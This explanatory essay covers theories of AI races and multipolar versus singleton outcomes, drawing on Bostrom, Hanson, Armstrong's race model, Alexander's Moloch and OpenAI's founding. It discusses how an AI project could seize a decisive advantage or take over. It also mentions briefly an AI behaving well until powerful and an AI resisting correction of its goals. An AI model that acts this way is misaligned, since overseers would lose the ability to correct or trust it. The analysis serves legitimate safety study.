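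Bostrom expected brain emulation to need a large, well-funded project, but thought that a small team or even one person might take the last step to a human-level AI if its design was simple. He wrote that this would be more likely if researchers had published most of the earlier work or released it as open-source software. Openness would let more people into the race, but it would also make it easier for a very small group to win by building on others' work.

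That outcome would probably not last long if a government noticed. Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and to steal, buy or destroy projects abroad. But he thought they might not see a takeoff coming, because officials might associate the subject with cranks and companies might lobby against anything that cast doubt on a profitable business. Even the Manhattan Project started only after several physicists made an extraordinary effort to persuade the government.

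### Whether the winner would take over

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to form a singleton, and Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive advantage in AI would be as restrained. Some prominent people had wanted the United States to go further. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet government accepted international control of atomic weapons.

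The American government tried a milder course with the Baruch plan of 1946. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none could block its own punishment. Stalin refused because he expected his side to lose every vote. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of such early proposals to a lack of American interest as well as to Stalin's distrust.

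How much this shows about restraint depends on whether the United States could have won. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought it probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but did not use that advantage. If so, a real power passed up a chance to rule the world. But if a few early bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, the case is no evidence that a winner would hold back.

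Bostrom listed several things that restrain people and asked whether each would restrain an AI. Most people value each extra dollar or acre less as they get more. Someone who is comfortable usually won't stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally, like the one in Yudkowsky's example of 10 units against 1,000, would be less cautious. People also obey moral rules whatever the consequences. They hesitate before irreversible acts because revolutions often disappoint those who start them, but a superintelligence might foresee the results of such acts more clearly.

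Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty may then throw out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five may throw out the other fifteen. Everyone in the original hundred therefore has good reason to leave the rules alone. A single AI with one set of goals would not face this problem, though a group of people who controlled an AI still might. Bostrom thought such a group might also avoid it if new technology let its members make promises they could not break.

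The last restraint is the death and destruction that conquest would cause. Conquering the world with atomic bombs in 1947 would have killed enormous numbers of people. Bostrom asked what a country would do if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, or could persuade the world's population to accept a common government through very good propaganda. If the aim was a fair world government, he doubted that there would be a cogent moral objection. Many people would consider the use of irresistible propaganda a sufficient moral objection in itself.

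Bostrom concluded that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than earlier powers to form a singleton. The argument about cost applies to human governments as much as to machines, and it gets stronger as the advantage grows. The argument about motives is weaker. Bostrom showed that an AI need not share human restraints, but a particular AI might still have them, depending on the goals its makers managed to give it.

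A leader could try to avoid all this by promising to share its technology, but its rivals would have to believe the promise. At Reykjavík in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences that the United States planned to develop, so that both superpowers would be protected. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

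## Competing teams and competing AIs: what theory predicted for a multipolar world by 2014

Bostrom used six races to show how far ahead a first project might finish. A race can also change how carefully the competitors work, and if several finish, they continue to compete afterwards. Before 2015, several writers had examined competition both during and after a race, and none assumed that having many competitors would in itself be safe.

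### A race in which precautions slow a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

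A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution helps a team only as much as extra ability equal to a tenth of the range. If μ is a half, the least able team can beat the most able one by dropping its precautions while the other keeps them.

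The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If there are two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, then both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Because they choose the same level, each wins half the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought this uncertainty about capability was close to the real situation, since AI groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it.

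If one team cuts its safety level from 0.5 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5, because the AI has an even chance of working, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But its AI is also more dangerous in the half of all cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

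With five teams, a team that makes the same small cut from 0.5 still gains 0.005 but loses only 0.002, because it now wins just one time in five. Each team therefore does better by cutting corners until all of them are down to 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. A team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful.

When no team knows anything about capability, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams (n). If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the two teams in the example take full precautions, and the five teams choose 0.4 instead of 0.2.

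### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
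| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, neither team knows its own capability, and both take full precautions. Once each learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it will probably lose and cuts its precautions, so a slightly stronger team has to cut its own to stay ahead. The same pressure then reaches stronger teams, until each team's safety level is only half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5, for example, would have taken full precautions without this knowledge, but now chooses a safety level of 0.75.

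When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 above the second team's and enmity is 0.5. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.6 without being overtaken. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a working AI. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success. That is as good as a 30% chance of succeeding itself, so it has no reason to overtake. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can keep its safety level at just 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of ending in disaster.

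In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported that more competitors meant more risk in every scenario, but the formulas don't quite support this. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ, the importance of capability, at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, although complete ignorance is never worse than either.

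Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge and steering research towards methods where carelessness gains little. They also wanted to reduce enmity between teams by building trust, starting joint projects and sharing discoveries. Bostrom later argued, however, that openness could make a race closer.

Bostrom's book also suggested lowering enmity by promising everyone a share of the winnings. There seems to be more than one empty galaxy for each person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion of them, so they should prefer a shared prize to a race for all of it. As with Gorbachev, though, a promise to share reassures only people who believe it.

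### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a vague idea of one another's capability, dislike some rivals more than others, and may not know how safe their own systems are. In a real race, teams would also reduce their precautions over time in response to one another, whereas the model includes only the end result.

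Commenters in LessWrong's *AI Arms Race* wanted to add a government regulator to the model, and one argument there was that developers would need some kinds of safety just to make a system that works. In the model, precautions only slow a team down. But competition can also reward care, because a company whose delivery robots keep hitting pedestrians will not win many customers. This incentive helps least with the danger that most worried Bostrom, an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to, because customers would notice nothing wrong beforehand.

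The model assumes that everyone knows how many teams are competing, but believing that a rival is close to success can be enough to start a race. Bostrom pointed out that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany was close to one.

The model gives its worst results only when losing is terrible. If Hanson was right that the gains from AI would spread, a team would lose little by coming second, so enmity (e) would be low and the model would predict little danger. If Yudkowsky was right that one project would get everything, e would be close to 1. The model therefore shows that having many teams is dangerous when each expects the first to take nearly everything, but not whether it is dangerous in general. The fear that one team will take nearly everything is also what makes people want AI in many hands.

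### Copying workers until the wage equals their cost

The race model stops when the first AI works. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already studied what might follow if no single power took over. He expected computers to match the brain's processing power before anybody could write a program with human intelligence. People might then upload a brain by modelling its small parts, without understanding how the whole works. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing what the program is for.

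An uploaded contract lawyer, unlike a human one, can copy herself and immediately have a second lawyer with all her training. She can borrow the money for a computer to run the copy and perhaps a body. If the copy can repay the loan and still think life worth living, she may well make it, and she then has the same reason to make another.

Suppose a million lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and pay is inversely proportional to their number. Running a copy costs $10,000 a year, including the loan, so the first copy earns $90,000 after costs. At two million lawyers, the wage is $50,000 and a new copy still earns $40,000 after costs. At ten million, the wage is $10,000, a new copy only just covers its costs, and copying stops.

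These figures are only an illustration, but the final wage doesn't depend on how much legal work people want. If clients wanted five times as much, there would be fifty million lawyers, and they would still earn $10,000, because any higher wage would make it profitable to run another copy. If better computers halved the running cost every two years, the wage would fall to about $310 after ten years, which is too little for a human lawyer to live on.

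Hanson's argument holds even if most uploads would refuse to work for so little. If a few will accept, and there are enough of them that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up, their copies can fill the profession. Investors would look for such people because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected copies of one person to make up a large part of any trade, and the values of the whole upload population to come from a few originals who thought life worth living even when it was hard.

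He thought low wages were normal for living things, and that people had escaped them for a few centuries because their economies grew faster than their populations. *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes his calculation of why such growth can't last. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, but our descendants could reach only about 10^70 atoms in that time. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, already have far more children than their neighbours, and would in time outnumber them. This would take ordinary humans many generations, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build computers.

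Hanson worked the scenario out at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about "ems", his word for emulated people. He still expected emulation to come first. In a talk on the same subject, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. AI has since progressed much faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

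The wage argument still holds, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. Hanson's picture of who the workers would be holds up less well, because copies of human beings would start with human feelings and attachments, whereas a trained or programmed AI might have neither.

### Income without work

In 1994, Hanson advised his readers to prepare for falling wages by owning assets. An economy full of cheap, skilled workers would produce far more, he argued, so the total value of land, buildings and companies should rise even as human skills lost their market value. He suggested that people spread their savings widely and look for ways to sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares.

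In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a world of many competing superintelligent powers, with secure property rights and little regulation. He compared human workers to horses. Ploughs and carriages at first made horses more useful, but tractors and cars later replaced them. America had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after owners had sent many for slaughter. The number later recovered to almost 10 million because Americans had become rich enough to ride for fun. Some people might likewise keep their jobs because customers wanted a human musician or priest.

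People, unlike horses, also own capital. Owners of capital had long received about 30% of the world's income, and workers about 70%. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners, and families with no savings would have no income. If the economy also grew tenfold, total income from capital would be about 33 times what it was. A family that had lived on $50,000 a year, $5,000 of it from savings, would then receive about $167,000 without working, provided it kept its share of the world's capital, including the new machines.

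Bostrom noted that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden, both rich countries, reported owing more than they owned. He thought that if the economy grew enough, governments could easily support them through taxes or by selling public land. One country might be able to support every human on Earth with no larger a share of its income than many countries already spent on foreign aid. He worried more that if people kept having children, and in time had more of them, the payments would be split among more and more people until each received barely enough to live on.

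Machines might also be better investors than people, since a machine could supply both the money and the skill. If people and machines started with equal wealth, and people's wealth grew at 5% a year and the machines' at 10%, people would be eleven times as rich after fifty years but would own only 9% of everything. That could be acceptable to somebody who cares about comfort, but probably not to somebody who wants people to decide their own future, because machines that owned 91% of everything would have little need to respect people's property.

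Hanson had considered whether uploads might take everything. He compared them to short people, who don't rise one night and kill the tall because they fear being the next victims, like the conspirators in Bostrom's later example, and because some of their best friends are tall. He saw more danger where groups live apart, as neighbouring nations or slaves and masters do. He therefore wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people under the same laws, and thought that treating them as property would be especially unwise. The argument is sensible for uploads, who would begin with human friends and relations, but it is weaker for AIs that have none, and it fails for a billion copies that trust one another completely.

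### Workers whom employers can design

The chapter then turns to the machines, which might greatly outnumber people and might be conscious. Bostrom thought it would hardly matter whether the law called them slaves or free workers. If wages fell to the cost of staying alive, a free worker would have nothing left to spend, and a slave's owner would pay for the same necessities. If the law set a higher wage, investors would copy workers who liked to give the extra money back.

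An emulated shop assistant might live for a single day. By closing time it would be tired, and replacing it with a copy saved that morning would cost less than letting it sleep. Each copy would wake up feeling rested, remember a recent holiday and a stirring speech, and start work eagerly. The prospect of its life ending that evening would not trouble it much, because employers would not have chosen to copy anyone who brooded about death.

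Hanson expected something similar but minded it much less. He thought uploads would come to regard losing a copy as people regard forgetting a party because they were drunk. He didn't think it was a misfortune for an upload to be one of many poor copies instead of a single rich person, because she had chosen it, as parents choose to have children when they could be richer without them. People who never uploaded could live on their investments, and uploads who resisted copying could be rich and practically immortal. He thought almost everyone could be better off, and if governments had to act at all, he wanted them to tax copying, not forbid it.

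He even wanted the technology sooner. If politicians delayed it while computers kept improving, the first few uploads could run very fast from the start and make billions of copies, leaving little work for anyone who uploaded later. An early transition would be more gradual and spread the opportunities more widely.

Bostrom accepted much of this economics but did not take comfort from it, as Hanson did. In his account, the workers' feelings would be a matter of design. If employers got the best work from joyful people, the emulations might live in something like paradise, with virtual mountain palaces that cost almost nothing. If they got it from anxious people who thought only about avoiding mistakes, there might be trillions of lives of dull misery. Bostrom didn't claim to know which was more likely, but he said that nobody could rule out the bad case and that somebody ought to keep the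 power to step in.

He also repeated his 2004 argument that competition might eventually leave no conscious minds, and called such a world a "Disneyland without children".

Their disagreement is partly about how much a worker's consent shows. For Hanson, an upload who agrees to be copied has judged that the copy's life will be worth living, and nobody is in a better position to judge. But if investors copy only the few people in the world who would agree to almost anything, the agreement of a billion copies is no better evidence than the agreement of those few. Hanson could reply that natural selection also made human beings want to live, yet few people conclude from this that human lives are worthless. That is a strong reply for minds much like ours, but it doesn't help with minds that are not conscious, since an unconscious program could also agree to be copied.

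### How a divided world might still end in a singleton

Bostrom doubted that such a world would stay divided, and described three ways in which one power might end up in charge after all.

Even if no project wins the first race, one might win a later one. Suppose two projects become superintelligent three days apart, and neither can overpower the other. Both now do research a thousand times as fast as people can, so three days are worth about eight years of human work. If another great breakthrough is possible, such as a move from emulations to a much better kind of AI, the leading project could make it and take control before the other caught up. Bostrom called this breakthrough a second transition. He added that the lead would not be enough if spying and copying had sped up as much as research, because the advantage depends on how steep the new jump is compared with the pace of everything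 else.

The winner might also be more willing to use its advantage than the United States was in 1945, because digital minds can keep backup copies. If a retaliatory strike destroyed nine-tenths of the attacker's population, but the attacker could restore them the next day, the threat of retaliation would be a much weaker deterrent.

A power might also simply grow, though big organisations waste effort because their members have their own interests, so managers have to supervise, audit and bargain. Shulman suggested that emulations might form "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Copies of one gifted person could be trained as an accountant, an electrical engineer and a soldier, and all would want the same thing. Such a group would need few managers and could delete workers it no longer needed without a dispute. A state could staff its police with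 copies of one loyal officer, replacing each after a short period so that none changed its views, and could afford one officer for every resident. Shulman pointed out that such a police force could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

This is a good reason to expect larger organisations, but not clearly a reason to expect only one. If every great power became a superorganism, all of them would be free of internal conflict, and their relative power might not change.

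The remaining way is a binding treaty. Bostrom noted that rivals may fail to sign one because they cannot check whether anyone is cheating. Superintelligence would give inspectors better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, but it would also help cheats. A leader could order a secret weapons programme, have the memory of the order erased, and then sincerely deny it. The powers may also need somebody to punish cheats. They could jointly design an enforcement agency strong enough to overrule any of them, which would itself be a singleton.

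Competing AIs may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from a deal. Suppose two AIs could make a deal worth 100 in total. If one can verifiably bind itself never to accept less than 99, the other must take 1 or get nothing. But the other could have bound itself earlier to refuse any unfair offer, and if both have bound themselves to demand 60, there is no deal and perhaps a war. Bostrom hoped a shared sense of fairness would lead them to agree, but he didn't know what would happen. He thought a treaty might create a singleton almost immediately, or the powers might fight a war that one side won or that never ended.

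He concluded that even a stable multipolar world would not guarantee a good outcome. Each AI would still need goals its makers could accept, and there would also be the problem of getting rivals to cooperate.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later defended the opposite view. If each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, then a single AI that takes over has only a one-in-ten chance of being on humanity's side. If there are fifty AIs and the chances are independent, about five are probably on humanity's side, and there is only about a 0.5% chance that none is. Those five might protect people by joining coalitions, as small states do. They admitted that a long war among AIs could kill everybody as bystanders, and that relying on a single AI might be safer if such wars were likely enough. Their case also depends on independence. If all fifty AIs were built from one template, the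 chance that none was on humanity's side would be much closer to 90%.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander popularised the worry about competition in July 2014, a year and a half before he criticised OpenAI. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) takes the name of an ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who blamed the god for the misery of modern cities. Alexander asked who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes his explanation that treating the system as a person helps people see how unlike a person it is.

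He called such situations multipolar traps. People compete for one thing, one of them gains an advantage by sacrificing something else they all value, and the others must do the same or lose. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen examples in the essay. The most useful is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use filters, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The others notice and do the same, and eventually the lake is polluted again.

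Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence* that month, and his remedy resembles Bostrom's singleton. A government can make fish farmers use filters, but, as Bostrom had argued in 2004, a strict government may lose to a laxer rival. Alexander hoped people would one day build a superintelligence, which he called a Gardener, that cared about human values and was strong enough to keep competition from destroying them. He said little about how to give it those values, the problem that takes up most of Bostrom's book.

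Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objected that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are 100% selfish, and argued that the results change if they are only 95% selfish. In the lake example, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farmers $999 between them. If he values each dollar of theirs at five cents, their loss counts as $50 to him, and he still comes out $249 ahead. He would have to value their money at about 30% of his own to leave the filter on. But if the filter cost $40, 5% would be enough, and many real problems are probably like that. Farmers can also watch one another, shame cheats and vote for a rule, as real communities often do.

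This sort of kindness lasts only if kind people are not steadily replaced. Human character changes slowly, so farmers have generations to agree on rules. Hanson's uploads could be copied in an afternoon, and a lender choosing between two equally skilled uploads would copy the one that earned more, even if it was less kind.

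## 2015 to January 2016: What OpenAI's founders and their critics took from the theory

Bostrom's book soon had readers with the money to act on it. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Altman understood the control problem months before he helped found OpenAI. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that a superhuman machine need not be evil to be deadly. It might wipe people out because it could use their resources for some other goal, just as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without bearing them any ill will.

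Readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about what to do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on AI. Musk and Altman decided to build AI themselves.

### Altman's plan of June 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

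On 24 June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called, without giving a reason, the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

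The plan combined a race to be first with a promise to share afterwards. In wanting to be first, Altman was closer to Drexler's idea of a responsible leading force than to a balance of power. If the laboratory had got far ahead, five wealthy men from the technology industry would have decided the hard cases for everyone, at least until the technology had spread. That would have been the capture by a small group that Altman wanted to avoid.

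Altman also set limits on openness from the start. He expected the group to keep discussing which work to open-source, and he planned to publish a letter on regulation once the laboratory was running. On 20 November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

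### What the founders said in public

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the launch statement on 8 December. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated", and Altman did not want AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". OpenAI's final version, three days later, instead called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied this wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. The statement on OpenAI's website now has "as possible", without "safely". Alexander's quotation of 17 December also lacks the word, so somebody may have changed the text within the week. The word "safely" allowed OpenAI to hold something back if sharing it was dangerous, and the version without it set no such limit.

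While OpenAI's founders were choosing a name, Musk suggested "Freemind" as a contrast with DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He summed up DeepMind's outlook as "one ring to rule them all". According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Altman thought "Freemind" conveyed the right spirit.

Musk and Altman made their fullest public case in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quoted. Musk said that there were two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to be freely available, "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower Dr. Evil, the film villain, if he used its work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good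 and together contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to do the same, but thought nothing could contain a single dominant AI.

Altman also promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, although people who adapted it would not have to share their changes. Google could therefore combine OpenAI's discoveries with its own secret ones. If Google was a year ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI was a year ahead of everybody else, publishing everything would let everybody else catch up with OpenAI but leave Google a year ahead. To stop Google from dominating, OpenAI would also have had to catch up with Google, perhaps with the help of outsiders who built on its work.

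### The founders' argument, step by step

The founders never wrote their argument out in full, but the emails and the interview suggest these premises.

1. Somebody will build AI far more capable than people. This came from the theory. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban, and Altman told Musk much the same.
2. The greatest danger is a single AI far stronger than everything else, because nothing could correct it. This came from the theory too, and it is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. But Bostrom also thought that a good singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters, and the founders did not mention that.
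3. If researchers share their work, many AIs of about equal strength will exist at the same time. The theorists disputed this. Hanson expected many competitors with or without openness, while Yudkowsky thought one AI could leave the rest behind within weeks.
4. Each AI will do what its user wants. The theorists left this open, and Bostrom spent much of his book on how hard it might be to achieve.
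5. Most users will want to stop the bad ones and will manage to act together. Altman relied on the first half, that most people are good. The second half was in dispute, since Alexander's fish farmers all want a clean lake and still pollute it.
6. Defence will keep up with attack. The theorists left this open as well. A thousand well-meaning owners of AIs could probably trace a fraud, but they might not be able to stop an epidemic that one malicious owner had started.

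From these the founders concluded that many AIs in many hands would be safer than one.

The conclusion is only that a world of many AIs would be less likely to end badly than one with a single dominant AI, so the premises do not have to be certain. If a single dominant AI would end badly six times in ten, a world of many AIs only has to do so less often. An objector therefore has to show that openness would make a bad outcome more likely.

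### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander tried to show this in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on 17 December. He compared OpenAI's plan to preventing a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a bomb that destroys a hemisphere if its builder makes a mistake. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, and instead described a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time, as in the formal race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a large enough lead to make up for the time she spent testing.

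Suppose Dr. Good needs five years to discover how to build an AI and two more to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral, working alone, would need eight years. If she keeps her work secret, she finishes a year ahead of him with a safe AI. If she publishes her discoveries after five years, he can switch on an untested AI at once, two years before hers is safe. Alexander concluded that open publication lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI research.

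The result depends on what Dr. Good publishes and when. If she releases her design only after the seventh year, Dr. Amoral gets a safe AI too. If she publishes only her safety methods along the way, he may use some of them. The result also depends on her being ahead. If Dr. Amoral is two years ahead instead, he learns little from her papers.

That second condition is awkward for Alexander, because he ended by reporting, based on conversations with people in the field, that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead with the help of academics and open-source programmers. He hoped its leaders at least had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman's plan to require the board's consent would have been such a process, but it was not yet public.

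### Why Alexander expected a hard takeoff

Alexander's first reason was evolution. He wrote that it took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only some tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagined an IQ scale based on how much evolutionary work each animal took, with roundworms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. The last tenth of a point separates *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, from modern humans, who have to pass laws to keep lions alive. Like Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein, the scale implies that an AI could seem harmless until just before it became dominant.

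Hanson's answer to Yudkowsky about chimpanzees applies here too. People fifty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but no nuclear weapons, so the step from spears to bombs is better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than for the power of better brains.

Alexander's second reason was that human intelligence has limits that don't apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons that grew faster might cause more cancer. He thought researchers might need to understand only enough basic principles to make an AI as clever as a cow. After that, they could reach human level by simulating 100 billion neurons, and go beyond it by simulating a trillion.

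Each added zero needs at least ten times as much computing power, however, and as with Bostrom's hardware overhang, a project may have no spare computers. This also weakens the claim about the most careless person in the world, who would need to own a supercomputer as well as the published plans. The danger would come from the most careless of the few organisations with enough hardware, and one of those might still be reckless.

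He added that inventors took all of history up to nineteenth-century Britain to build a vehicle as fast as a human, and only four more years to build one twice as fast. The history is doubtful, since horse-drawn chariots could outrun a person thousands of years earlier. Several British engineers were building locomotives at the same time, so even a sudden jump in speed did not put one of them far ahead of the rest.

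Alexander thought rapid AI progress would make AI harder to control. Google Maps has a simple task, and Google's engineers have refined it for years, yet it occasionally directs drivers over the edge of a canyon. Google can correct such mistakes, but an AI more powerful than people might resist correction, because it would judge the proposed change by its existing goals. If aliens announced that they had created human beings and had meant them to eat their children, people would fight rather than accept a gene that made them do it. Testing an AI when it was only as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about its later behaviour, because a superhuman AI would have many more options.

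### Four combinations of speed and control

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach made most sense in a slow takeoff with many adjustable AIs of similar ability, where the main question would be who controlled them. The table gives his view for each combination of takeoff speed and control, with an assessment of the effect of openness.

| Takeoff | Control | Alexander's view of openness | Assessment |
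|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Easy | It makes most sense here, but the benefit is small | Little harm, but rivals would probably catch up anyway |
| Slow | Hard | He does not discuss this case separately | Mixed, because more people can find faults but nobody can recall faulty copies |
| Fast | Easy | It is harmful, because a villain can use the research | It mainly affects who wins |
| Fast | Hard | It is disastrous, because the most careless builder goes first | Harmful |

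When takeoff is slow and control is hard, people have years to notice that their AIs misbehave. Outsiders who can inspect the code might find faults that its makers missed. But those faults are harder to correct once anyone can download the AI. Google can correct Google Maps for everyone because it runs the service, whereas a laboratory can't make every owner of a downloaded AI install a correction. Owners who think the correction will slow the AI down have a reason to refuse it. In this case, sharing research into faults is probably more useful than releasing the finished systems.

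Alexander thought that if takeoff was fast and control was easy, Dr. Evil would be a real threat and nobody should give him their research. The founders could reply that without openness the winner would be whichever company was already ahead, which might be no better than he is. Openness would then give more people a chance of winning but would not divide the power among them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the leading company compares with the others that have enough hardware to win.

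A takeoff lasting months fits neither of Alexander's cases. Suppose the first project needs four months after reaching human level to become unstoppable. If secrecy gives it a six-month lead, no rival reaches human level in time. If everybody has its code, the lead might shrink to one month, so the second project reaches human level three months before the first becomes unstoppable. If AI is easy to control, publication turns a monopoly into a possible balance of power, which is the best case for the founders. If AI is hard to control, publication leaves several owners of half-tested AIs with a month or less to spare for safety work.

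### Whether governments would stop a slow monopolist

Even where openness made the most sense, Alexander doubted that people needed it. Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft despite widespread fears that it would use Windows to take over the internet, and anyone who disliked Windows could install Linux or a pirated copy. He also dismissed the worry that AI would make the rich richer, because software costs almost nothing to copy. But an AI also needs a computer to run on, and if that computer is expensive, a free copy is of little use to a poor user.

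His other answer was that the government could break up a company that monopolised AI, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft, and pass regulations against anyone who used AI to exploit people. He thought it would probably act if it noticed someone a quarter as powerful as itself. An AI user could therefore win only by defeating the American military before the government could respond, which would require a fast takeoff.

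The Microsoft case supports this only in part. The Justice Department sued in 1998 and won a break-up order in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2001. If a company started with 1% of the government's power and doubled it every year, it would reach a quarter of the government's power after a little over four and a half years and equal it two years later. A government that noticed at a quarter and took three years to act, as long as the Microsoft case had lasted by 2001, would be too late. If the company's power doubled every five years, the government would have ten years to act and would probably succeed. Alexander's claim is therefore convincing for a takeoff lasting decades but doubtful for one lasting a few years.

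The government also has to want to act. A company that supplied the army with its AI might have powerful allies, and Bostrom had warned that companies would lobby against anything that threatened a profitable business. If the government seized the AI instead, it would become the monopolist. The safeguard Alexander describes offers little protection against that, or against a dictatorship that develops its own AI.

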